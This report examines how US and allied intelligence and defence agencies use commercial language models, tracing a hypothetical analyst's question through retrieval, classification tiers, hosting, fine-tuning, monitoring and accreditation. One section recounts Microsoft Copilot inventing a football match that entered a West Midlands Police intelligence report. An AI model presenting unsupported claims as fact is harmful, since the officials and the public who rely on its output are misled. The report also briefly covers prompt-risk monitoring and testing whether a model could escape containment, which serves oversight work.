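# Commercial language models in military and intelligence analysis: do internal versions add real safeguards?

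## What is intelligence analysis, and what would a safeguard have to protect?

Intelligence analysis is the work of turning collected information, much of it secret and some of it wrong, into judgments that a government can act on. In the United States, 18 organisations share this work, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the intelligence branches of the armed forces. Together they are called the intelligence community. These agencies and their counterparts abroad now give analysts language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that answer written requests by producing likely text. Many are commercial products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that a government runs or accesses inside its own approved computing environment. These versions are internal tools, as opposed to the public versions that consumers and companies buy. Whether an internal tool is safer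 depends on what needs protecting, which is easier to see after following a single question through the system.

### From a question to a briefing

Suppose a general asks, "Is unit X preparing to move?" Unit X is an invented armoured brigade stationed near a border that matters to the general's government. Few people are entitled to ask such a question. *What is Intelligence?*, a page by ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, lists the customers named in US law: the president, the National Security Council, heads of departments and agencies, senior military commanders and Congress.

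The intelligence community's public guide, *How the IC Works*, divides the work that follows into planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. In planning, officials turn the general's question into tasks for collectors. The collectors might return with a satellite image of railway flatcars beside the brigade's depot, an intercepted phone call about fuel, word from a human source that the brigade has cancelled leave, and a post on a local forum complaining about closed roads. All of this is raw intelligence, because nobody has examined it thoroughly yet. Specialists then interpret the image, translate the call and put the source's account into a form others can follow.

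*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) gives the fullest public description of an analyst's day. It draws on workshops that SCSP, an American research group, and ASPI, an Australian one, held with practitioners and technologists. The analyst sorts the new reports against what she already knows. If the brigade exercises every autumn, the flatcars may mean nothing. She settles on a central argument, picks the few strongest pieces of evidence for it and drafts a key judgment that unit X is probably preparing to move within two weeks. In a stage called coordination, colleagues who follow the country's politics or its railways check that the draft fits what they know, because the finished paper will present the organisation's view rather than hers. Supervisors and editors then review it, partly to make sure that a hurried reader can interpret it in only one way. A briefer takes the result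 to the general, whose next question, about where the unit will move, starts the cycle again.

A language model could be used at almost any of these points. It could translate the phone call, but confusing "we have fuelled" with "we will fuel" would change the answer, and later readers who don't know the language would miss the mistake. It could search years of reporting for earlier moves by the same brigade, or summarise this week's reporting. The volume alone makes that attractive. Coulthart, Keller and Young (2023), in *What ChatGPT Can and Can't Do for Intelligence*, cite an estimate that an analyst reading everything about one second-tier country had to read 20,000 words a day in 1995 and about 200,000 in 2015. A model could also draft the judgment or argue against it. Coulthart and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, play devil's advocate against the Iran section of a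 published US threat assessment. The output included a criticism of vague wording on cyber operations and a request for a timeline on a possible nuclear weapon.

They compared its analytic work to an entry-level analyst's first draft. *Large language models and intelligence analysis*, an early article from the British technology trade association techUK, made a similar comparison to "an extremely junior analyst" and called it unlikely that anyone would trust a model with finished reports for the foreseeable future. That forecast now looks wrong. *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time in 2025. He expects AI "coworkers" to help draft key judgments and to compare drafts with the intelligence community's tradecraft standards,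 its written rules for sound analysis.

Some practitioners don't want all of this work made faster. At the SCSP and ASPI workshops, they warned that analysts become experts by sorting reports, and that a filter which passes on only the most relevant items removes the marginal ones they learn from. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note in the CIA's journal, Pfaff (2026) argues that a model that summarises and proposes hypotheses affects how the analyst frames the problem before she starts to reason. If the summary on unit X opens with the flatcars, movement becomes the explanation against which she judges the others. Pfaff offers no experimental evidence, but the argument suggests that a model used only for summarising can still influence the analysis.

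### How a language model answers

During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model becomes good at predicting the next piece of text in the documents it is shown. Further training steers it towards useful replies. When the analyst types her question, the model computes a probability for every fragment of text that could come next, picks a likely one, adds it to the text so far and repeats the calculation. Newer models often write out intermediate working or call other programs before they reply, but they still build their text this way.

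This has two consequences for unit X. The model calculates a fluent sentence about the brigade in the same way whether or not the sentence is true, and nothing in the calculation checks it against the world. The weights of a commercial model also hold only what the training text contained up to some date, so they contain nothing from this morning's intercept.

Retrieval deals with the second problem and eases the first. Before the model answers, a search program finds the passages in a chosen store of documents that best match the question and gives them to the model with the question. The model can then draw on the intercept and cite it. SCSP and ASPI fairly describe this as lowering the chance of a wrong inference, since the search may still miss the one report that matters, the report may be mistaken, or the model may misstate what it has been given. In Air University's *Measuring LLM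 Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, officers of a US Air Force wing call models with retrieval exceptionally good at quick overviews, but they pose as an open research question how anyone can verify that such a summary is traceable to its underlying sources.

### Which system may hold which document

Retrieval works only where the documents are stored, and governments sort documents into tiers. The forum post about closed roads is unclassified. The next tier up in the American scheme is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not classified. *Large Language Models*, DeLaCerda's guide for US military lawyers, gives law enforcement reports, personnel files and health records as examples, and notes that defence staff may handle such material only on the department's own systems or those of approved contractors. The classified tiers are graded by the harm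 that release could cause, and the lowest is confidential. Under the executive order that President Obama signed in 2009, information is secret if its release could reasonably be expected to cause serious damage to national security, and top secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave.

Each tier has its own systems, which officials accredit, meaning they formally decide that a system is secure enough for that tier. A paper that combines material from several tiers normally takes the highest marking among them. So if the intercept is secret and the human source is top secret, the analyst's full answer belongs on a top secret system, and a language model that helps her write it has to run there too. A model on the unclassified network would have access only to the forum post. Even with the right clearance, staff are supposed to see only what their task requires.

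### Four kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is anything that lowers a stated risk, and the risks in the story of unit X are of different kinds.

**Data protection** keeps the question, the documents and the answer away from people who should not have them. The question needs as much protection as the rest, because anyone who reads "Is unit X preparing to move?" learns what the general is worried about. DeLaCerda describes two ways a prompt can leak. First, someone may gain access to the stored text. For example, soon after the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek launched, researchers found more than a million records, including user inputs, exposed to the public. Second, the maker may train a later model on users' prompts, so one person's text could in theory appear in another's answer. Makers reduce this second risk by letting users opt out of such training or by asking for their consent first.

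A failure of this kind may have occurred at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the summer of 2025. Politico reported that its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, none of the documents was classified, but they were marked "for official use only", and the uploads set off internal security alerts. The agency said that he had been given access for short-term, limited use. In a letter, Grassley (2026), writing as chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked whether the story was accurate, what the permission covered and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the files.

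**Limits on use** forbid certain acts even when the data is secure. They come from law, agency rules and the maker's usage policy, the contract terms that set out what a customer may do with a model. The best-documented American failure concerns Section 702, a since-repealed surveillance law that allowed agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026) explains that agencies also collected large numbers of Americans' calls and emails, which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and other agencies then searched. The law required court-approved procedures for searches and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, put extra restrictions on the FBI. Government reviewers still saw improper FBI searches increase from about 2016. The DOJ Office of the Inspector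 General, the Justice Department's watchdog, reports that reviewers traced many of them to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the rule, and that staff ran many as batch jobs, in which one bad search term could produce many violations at once.

Reported compliance later improved. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) cites a compliance rate of 98.6 percent for searches about Americans and attributes most of the remaining violations to typing errors and similar slips. The Brennan Center for Justice (2026), which campaigns on these issues, objects that the FBI had used search tools whose queries nobody tracked or audited, so the true number of searches in 2024 and 2025 is unknown. If that is right, the 98.6 percent covers only the searches that overseers could see. These were database searches rather than chatbot requests, but a model with retrieval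 also runs searches, and can run many for a single question.

**Accuracy** is the safeguard against false claims. In October 2025 West Midlands Police in England gave a local safety group a written intelligence report on supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv, who were due in Birmingham for a match. The report said the club had last played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), the chief inspector's letter to the Home Secretary, reports an interviewee's account that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and was a hallucination. A hallucination is content presented as fact without support in the model's sources or knowledge.

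The group had advised the original ban on away fans eight days earlier, so the invented match did not cause it. But the group's chair had said that it would use the new report to consider the matter afresh. The report also falsely said that 5,000 Dutch officers were on the streets at an earlier match in Amsterdam, where the Dutch police counted 1,200. Cooke ties only the West Ham claim to Copilot, but the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some of the key claims about disorder in Amsterdam also began as a Copilot query, and that senior officers later repeated them to Parliament.

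**Accountability** means that someone can trace a judgment back to its grounds and to the people who made it. It was missing in the same case. The force relied heavily on a video call with Dutch commanders, but nobody recorded the call, and the officer who took part threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. Cooke could not establish what the Dutch commanders had said. The chief constable told the inspectors and Parliament that the force had not used AI for the report, but another witness contradicted him. In August 2026 the police conduct watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member who allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

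Intelligence agencies have not settled this for their own work either. Pfaff writes that current rules do not establish how to audit a model's influence on a judgment. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* reports that Ellis has said CIA analysts are still experimenting with how to validate and cite the tools' output.

### Why "is it safer?" has no single answer

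The four kinds of safeguard can fail separately. A secure network would not have prevented the invented match in the West Midlands report. The report also contained sensitive intelligence that the force should have blacked out, and it later leaked to the press. A fact-checker would not have caught the missing redactions.

They can also conflict. If the analyst's model has access to everything her agency holds, it will probably miss less about unit X, but she could then run a forbidden search just by asking a careless question. Keeping a log of every prompt, as Pfaff recommends, lets investigators reconstruct how a judgment came about, but a spy who gets into the log can learn what the whole agency is worried about.

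Whether a safeguard is adequate can depend on who is using the system. DeLaCerda points out that a model approved for controlled unclassified information (CUI) may keep outsiders away but still expose a lawyer's prompts to colleagues on the same system. In the military justice system, those colleagues can include the opposing prosecutor.

Changing supplier can have a similar effect. Early in 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to lift restrictions that kept its models out of domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense One reports that the defence secretary then designated Anthropic's products a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out. The company has brought a legal challenge. Ellis, without naming Anthropic, said that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain its use of AI and would spread its work across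 several suppliers. If an agency replaced one model with another on the same accredited network, its documents would be as well protected as before, but it might lose a limit on how it could use the model, and no security test of the network would detect that loss.

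## Which commercial models have reached analysts, and for what work?

American agencies have already changed suppliers. Since 2024 they have tried most of the leading commercial models, ordered one removed from military systems, and made three others available to a workforce of about 3 million, few of whom analyse intelligence. Officials publish a good deal about how the wider workforce uses the models but very little about how intelligence analysts use them.

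### From Osiris to the classified networks

The CIA's Osiris is the first widely used language-model tool that the agency has discussed in public. Bajak (2024) reported in the Associated Press article *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* that thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using Osiris on open-source material (information that anyone can find or buy). It writes annotated summaries and has a chatbot that answers analysts' follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, said that Osiris ran on several commercial models but would not name the suppliers. He said the agency was trying out all the major models, partly because they kept overtaking one another.

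Mulchandani also declined in May 2024 to say whether the CIA was using such models for anything major on classified networks. About a month later, a colleague, Lakshmi Raman, listed several classified uses at a conference run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Defense One's *The US intelligence community is embracing generative AI* reports that Microsoft offered GPT-4 on its top secret government cloud in May, and that two Claude 3 models became available on AWS's marketplace for intelligence agencies on 26 June. These announcements show only that an agency could obtain the models. Bajak noted that Microsoft's product still needed accreditation for classified work.

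Meanwhile, the armed forces were building chatbots for their own staff. The Air Force launched NIPRGPT, named after the Pentagon's unclassified network, in June 2024, and the Army had one called CamoGPT. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, later described the models from the Air Force's research laboratory, where NIPRGPT originated, as "homebrew".

In May 2025 the Army turned to Ask Sage, whose software lets users choose among models from different makers. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025) lists models from OpenAI, Google (Gemini) and the French company Mistral, along with several open-source ones. The Army agreed to spend up to $49 million over five years and planned to extend the service to its secret network within weeks.

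Claude went furthest into classified work. The military had integrated it into classified systems under a pilot programme before the dispute over contract terms ended the arrangement, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight other companies. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. SpaceX is included because it now owns xAI, which makes Grok. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported that ChatGPT and other systems would replace Claude on the classified networks.

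It is hard to tell how far that replacement has gone. The agreements commit the companies to deploying their products on networks for classified data. But in late September, Mazol said "we're going to proliferate frontier models", meaning the most capable ones, to the secret and top secret networks. Some may already have been running there by then, but he was describing a rollout that was far from finished.

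### GenAI.mil and its users

The largest deployment is GenAI.mil, an unclassified website where defence staff can choose among commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with a government version of Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would follow. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported that the military version, ChatGPT Mil, did not go live until 31 August, when a government version of Grok was also added. The Pentagon had intended to add Claude too, until it fell out with Anthropic. A federal judge ruled in late August that the Pentagon's actions against the company were "illegal and baseless".

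All three models on the site are authorised at Impact Level 5 (IL5), the US defence cloud standard that permits work with controlled unclassified information (CUI) but nothing classified.

Officials have released user numbers for GenAI.mil almost every month. The War Department published some of them, starting with *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Others come from officials' speeches, reported by DefenseScoop (2026); Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*; Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*; and Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

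| Date in 2026 | Number | What the official counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | over 1 million | unique users since launch | War Department |
| 1 May | over 1.3 million | staff who have used it | War Department |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | people "using AI every day" | DefenseScoop |
| Late June | over 1.6 million | staff who have used it | War Department |
| 2 July | almost 1.7 million | users | Kelley |
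| 22 September | 1.7 million | staff who have used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day | Harper |
| 24 September | over 2 million | users in one week | Graham |

Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael's June claim of 1.5 million daily users is almost certainly wrong, since it matches the total number of people who had ever logged in. The department also said in late June that staff had sent "tens of millions" of prompts in the first six months. Even 100 million would average only about 60 per user, or two or three a week. Mazol's figure of half a million regular users fits those numbers much better.

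The last two rows are harder to reconcile, because a site that 1.7 million people have ever used cannot have had 2 million users in a single week. Mazol may have been repeating an old total, since his number had barely changed from early July even though ChatGPT had arrived in between, or the two officials may have been counting different things. Either way, between half and two thirds of a workforce of 3 million had tried the site by late September, and perhaps one in six depended on it.

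The starting number of users is also uncertain. Michael said that the department had just 80,000 AI users in December 2025. Mazol gave the same number for the start of President Trump's second term, eleven months earlier. Both can be right only if use did not grow during 2025, the year the Army opened its Ask Sage service to soldiers and civilians. Use has grown since then, but the growth can't be reliably expressed as a precise multiple.

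### Office work

Most of this use is unrelated to intelligence. A person familiar with the work at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*) that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and much of it is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. The Pentagon expects ChatGPT Mil to help with planning, policy, logistics and administration, and Vincent's examples include filling in travel forms. For Grok, the department suggested market research for procurement staff and supply-chain management. In June, the department moved GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching defence policy documents, onto the site.

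The Army has published the most specific result. Its technology staff said that the Ask Sage service updated 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week. At ten minutes per description, people would have needed 50,000 hours. The Army converts that to 5.7 years, which assumes someone working around the clock, but it is about 25 ordinary working years. The announcement, which the Army had Ask Sage write, does not include the number of incorrect descriptions.

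Language models used for office work can still give politicians false information. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, describes officials using GenAI.mil for the reports Congress uses to oversee the department. A spending error in one of these reports could mislead a committee as badly as an error about a foreign brigade could mislead a general.

The user totals are nearly useless for studying how analysts use the models, though, because an intelligence officer who asks Gemini to shorten an email counts the same as one who asks it to assess a foreign army.

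### What analysts are known to have done

The earliest documented case, a 2019 Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) project called Sable Spear, predates ChatGPT. The DIA, which supplies intelligence to the US military, used it to investigate the illicit trade in Chinese fentanyl. A contractor, Rhombus Power, collected unclassified data, mostly from the internet, including hidden "dark web" sites. Bajak reports that, compared with human-only analysis, the operation found twice as many companies and 400 percent more people engaged in illegal or suspicious commerce. The system's generative component summarized evidence for possible criminal cases.

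Those are the best published numbers for this sort of work, but they measure the whole operation, including data collection and record matching, so they don't show how much the text-writing model contributed. Finding five times as many suspicious people is also an improvement only if most of them deserved suspicion, and Bajak gives no rate of false leads. Rhombus also says that it later predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80 percent certainty. A buyer can't judge from one correct forecast how often the company's 80 percent forecasts come true.

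Raman's 2024 list of the CIA's uses is the most detailed. She said analysts in classified settings used generative AI to search for material, help with writing, brainstorm and produce counterarguments. On open sources, it sorted news events by type and urgency and answered questions in ordinary language. She reported "a lot of success" with the open-source work but gave no measurements. A few months earlier, another CIA official, Gary Novotny, had said that at least one generative tool reduced the time analysts needed to run queries, but Defense One gives no figure for the reduction.

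The best account from inside a military unit is O'Donnell (2025), *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, in MIT Technology Review. O'Donnell interviewed two officers of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, which sailed the Pacific in 2024. They had used software from Vannevar Labs, a defence start-up, on thousands of open-source articles, reports, images and videos from the countries where they operated. One officer used it to translate and summarise foreign news, and the other to help write daily and weekly intelligence reports for commanders. Both found it much faster than working by hand, though the second said they still had to validate the sources. As with the CIA, the reported benefit is time saved. Neither officer said how many errors the reports contained before or after the unit adopted the software.

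The public knows least about the most important use, an intelligence report that the CIA had AI generate in 2025. In Defense One's account, Michael Ellis, the deputy director, said only that it was the agency's first, in a year when the CIA ran more than 300 AI projects. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as written with no human involvement. An analyst might have chosen the sources, corrected the draft and signed it off under Ellis's description, but not under Semafor's. Neither account includes the report's subject, the model used, who read the report or whether it turned out to be right.

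Commercial models have not suited every analyst. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images and makes maps, asked companies in December 2023 to propose a new type of generative model for imagery. Its director of innovation, Mark Munsell, told Bajak that existing models "don't understand the basics of geography". Models have improved a great deal since then, but a model's success with news articles does not mean it will work well on satellite images.

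### What leaders said in 2026

Intelligence leaders have become much more eager about language models in public, but not much more specific. In 2024 John Beieler, the AI lead at ODNI, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, warned against deploying a model quickly and discovering unwanted behaviour two or three years later. In June 2026 the CIA's director said the agency would take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*). He said that buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment. The CIA now aims to complete most purchases within six months. If it succeeds, analysts' models could change several times in the time one purchase used to take. Ratcliffe insisted that only people can decide which path to follow,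 but he named no model and gave no example of an analyst using one.

Ellis said more about the future. He said AI "coworkers" will be part of all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Within a decade, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks with some independence.

Military intelligence leaders have followed the same pattern. Bradley Hansell, the Pentagon's intelligence chief, told Congress in April that adopting AI was a "no-fail mission" for its intelligence agencies. He added that many details of the budget for it were classified (Hansell, 2026, *Remarks as prepared for HON Bradley D. Hansell*). In GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*, agency leaders credit AI with faster acquisition and analysis. The DIA's chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, discussed the agency's use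 of commercial tools with War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, which presents them as an aid to analysts rather than a replacement. *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agency is also combining AI with open-source intelligence in its work on cyber threats. These sources show that DIA analysts have the tools, but none gives a result that can be compared with Sable Spear.

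### Other countries

Semafor notes that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was using AI by 2024. In a joint Financial Times article that September, its chief and the CIA's director wrote that their services used generative AI to summarise, generate ideas and find important information in large volumes of data. They did not name a supplier.

In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French company Mistral. It covers Mistral's models, software and services, which will run on infrastructure under French control. Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models, and France could have adapted those without a contract. It is paying for support and for the rest of Mistral's range.

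NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System in 2025 from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Maven combines intelligence from many sources for commanders, including for targeting, and language models are one component. An analyst who uses Maven may therefore be working with a commercial model without opening a chatbot. Harper reports that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven in the United States.

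The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that Israel's military used Microsoft's cloud services to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, and had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft. A month later, the Guardian and +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic eavesdropping service, was training its own language model on intercepted Arabic conversations. Public models had been trained mostly on formal written Arabic, so they were poorly suited to phone calls in dialect.

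The clearest Chinese example is ChatBIT, a research project that adapted an early version of Meta's Llama, whose weights are public. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them at a leading military academy, had trained the model further on military dialogue and intended it for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta said its licence prohibited military use, but a company has little power over weights that others have already downloaded. The researchers' paper is not evidence that any Chinese analyst relied on ChatBIT.

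### What secrecy hides

Some of this secrecy has a good reason. A hostile service that knew which model an agency depended on could look for that model's weaknesses or try to plant false material in the data the model uses. That may be why Mulchandani would not name Osiris's suppliers.

It also means that the public hears about analytic uses mainly from people with an interest in them, such as the official who ran the project, the company that sold the software, or the director who wants a larger budget. They choose which cases to describe, and they have described successes. A case in which an agency had to withdraw a report because a model misread an intercept would be much more informative, but it would probably be classified. That no such case appears in the American public record is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

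Just as little is known publicly about the material that analysts give to the models. The Pentagon acknowledges that it buys commercial data, which can include the movements and browsing of Americans, but has not revealed how much. Just Security argues that a language model could search such data for everyone who seems to hold a particular political view, and studies of the technology support this claim. No one outside the government knows whether any analyst has tried such a search. Legislators also want to know more. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), which Senator Warren's office sent two months after the eight agreements, raised the issue of what the department tells Congress and the public about "how these tools are used at all".

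## How is a public model turned into an internal tool, and what does that protect?

Agencies rarely reveal what analysts type into these models, but officials have explained a fair amount about where the text goes. The best-documented case is ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil. In its launch announcement, which Vincent quotes, the department promised "a familiar commercial experience". But a defence official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* said that staff cannot put controlled unclassified information (CUI) into a commercial model, and that ChatGPT Mil was "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model".

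Staff see much the same chatbot as the public, but it runs on separate computers with its own accounts and storage. Building such a system takes roughly ten steps, most of which change the data's path but not the model's answers.

### Choosing a model and a place to run it

Breaking Defense (2024) reported that Pentagon and intelligence officials were reluctant to train their own models from scratch. Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who led the Pentagon's study group on generative AI, called such models "fricking expensive to build", and ODNI's John Beieler doubted that training one made sense for the intelligence community. The cheaper plan was to buy a commercial model, put a self-contained copy on a secure network and supply it with the department's own data.

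In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the resulting prototypes became the basis for the tools now on classified networks. The article draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that the government released after a lawsuit.

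The choice of model determines much of how the tool will answer, because the weights have the same strengths and blind spots wherever they run. The official who spoke to Nextgov preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text.

Hosting, by contrast, almost entirely concerns where the data goes. With the public version, a prompt travels over the internet to computers that the maker or its cloud provider runs for customers in general. ChatGPT Mil runs in what OpenAI calls "authorized government cloud infrastructure". Such infrastructure can share a building with other services. Google, for example, separates its government service with software rather than physically separate data centres, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, says this lets the company accredit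 new products faster than its competitors. It also means the separation depends on how good the software is.

A disconnected network goes further and removes the internet connection. According to Fortune (2024), a Microsoft executive said the model on the company's top secret cloud was the first major one to run fully cut off from the internet.

A government can also run a model whose weights are public, without involving the maker. Britain's Department for Business and Trade has tried this. In *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*, Lambert (2025) describes open models running in a private section of Amazon's cloud, isolated from the public internet and open only to authorised users. The first trial had 15 users. The department worried that a public tool might expose trade negotiations or companies' personal data. An intelligence agency could copy the design,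 but it could not use the leading models whose weights are secret.

Moving a model to another computer doesn't change its weights, so its answers should stay much the same, though they may get worse if the new computer is less powerful. Lambert's team was experimenting with larger models on smaller machines and assessing how much performance they lost. A model without live internet access cannot look things up online. ChatGPT Mil has a feature called Offline Search. Vincent's source at OpenAI said it gives detailed citations and can be refreshed with new information. The name suggests it searches a stored collection, in which case an answer about this morning's events depends on when someone last refreshed the collection.

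### Deciding who gets in and what the model receives

Operators must next control who can log in. A former defence official who helped prepare models for GenAI.mil told Nextgov that the work includes tracking users and their "unique security conditions". These controls determine who can send a prompt and which stored material the system may open for them, but they do not change how the model answers a given prompt.

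Connecting a model to internal documents changes both its answers and where the data goes. If retrieval adds an intercepted call about fuel to an analyst's question about a military unit, the answer may be quite different. But the text of the call, which used to be stored in one database, is now also in the prompt, the chat history and perhaps a log.

An article from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence, describes specialised models on disconnected networks that use retrieval and aren't "allowed to answer from memory". This overstates the control, because the same weights still produce every word. A designer can instruct a model to rely only on the documents it receives, but retrieval alone does not stop it from filling gaps with material from its training.

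GenAI.mil began with few connections. In DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*, Silas Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff who reviewed the site as a user, found that its agents could draw on public sources and uploaded files. They couldn't reach the department's email or SharePoint, the Microsoft system where many offices keep their documents. Pentagon policy favours more connections. In a January 2026 strategy memo published by the Department of War (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed services to deliver catalogues of their data, and of the ways to access it, "across all classification levels" within 30 days. The catalogues don't themselves grant access, but they show developers what they could connect.

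The operators can also write standing instructions, which are text that the system adds to every question. An agency might tell the model to give a report number for each claim, or to separate facts from judgments. This changes the answers but not the path the data takes. On GenAI.mil, ordinary users write such instructions too. Schaeffer made an agent that produces a brief on personnel recovery news each morning, and by April 2026 Nextgov reported that staff had built more than 100,000 agents. However, standing instructions can't guarantee how the model behaves. It processes them as text, together with the question, and usually follows them. If an analyst must not see a file, keeping the file out of the prompt is much safer than telling the model not to mention it.

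### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, so it can change every answer, including answers to questions unrelated to the examples.

The clearest public evidence of models built for this work comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, states that the department had used Claude Gov, a set of dedicated models for national security customers, since March 2025.

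OpenAI may have done something similar for classified work. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that required the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". OpenAI and the Pentagon call that document a draft and deny agreeing to its clause about refusals. But the agreement OpenAI signed on 27 February has the same heading, with all the text beneath it redacted. "Refinement" could mean fine-tuning or just better instructions.

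There is less reason to suspect that ChatGPT Mil was specially trained. OpenAI calls it a "custom version", but its announcement describes the hosting and safeguards and doesn't mention training on military text. At launch, ChatGPT Mil ran a model called 5.4 Terra, and OpenAI promised that GPT-5.6 Terra, its latest model, would follow soon. This suggests that the military gets the company's ordinary models, perhaps with adjustments.

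The Decoder, citing a report in MIT Technology Review, says the Pentagon has been discussing whether to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. This would be a much bigger change, because models on classified networks had so far only been able to read that data, not learn from it. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the training would use copies of the models inside a secure data centre. Officials planned to try unclassified data first.

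Such a model might give better answers about unit X, because it could have learned from decades of secret reporting on similar brigades, but it would also be harder to contain. The experts cited in daily.dev's summary of the same MIT Technology Review report thought leaks to the public internet were manageable, and worried more about leaks between military departments whose staff have different clearances, for example of an operative's identity. Before each search, a retrieval system can check which documents the user may see. Training spreads traces of a document through the model's weights, so access to that document can no longer be restricted separately. The safe course would be to give the whole model the highest marking of anything in its training data, but then fewer people could use it.

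### Logging, testing and accreditation

The company keeps the record of what people ask a public version, but the government can keep that record to itself when it uses an internal tool. In the Claude Gov system, a monitoring program scores prompts for risk and records the scores. According to the District Court, Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the program cannot intervene or affect the model's behaviour. Logging of this sort changes only where the data goes.

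The model is tested before staff get access. The former official who spoke to Nextgov called preparing a leading model for GenAI.mil "arduous". The team has to find the computing power, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask. Two agencies share the security work. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's shared computing, builds the environment. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government secrets and intercepts foreign ones, looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

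Those tests mostly concern the container, but the court order also covers tests of the model inside it. Before a new Claude model goes into use, outside cloud providers and the department run security tests and evaluate its behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare the answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise the evaluation.

This account comes largely from Anthropic, which was trying to win a court case. However, the government took part in the tests and did not contradict the account, though it could have. There is therefore good reason to believe that somebody other than the maker examined the model. The order gives no scores or pass mark, so we can't tell from it how well Claude did. This evidence also doesn't establish that ChatGPT Mil went through the same evaluation.

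The last step is accreditation. ChatGPT Mil holds Impact Level 5 (IL5), the highest grade for unclassified material. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* explains that this approval covers the environment and the information, not which model is more accurate or better suited to a task.

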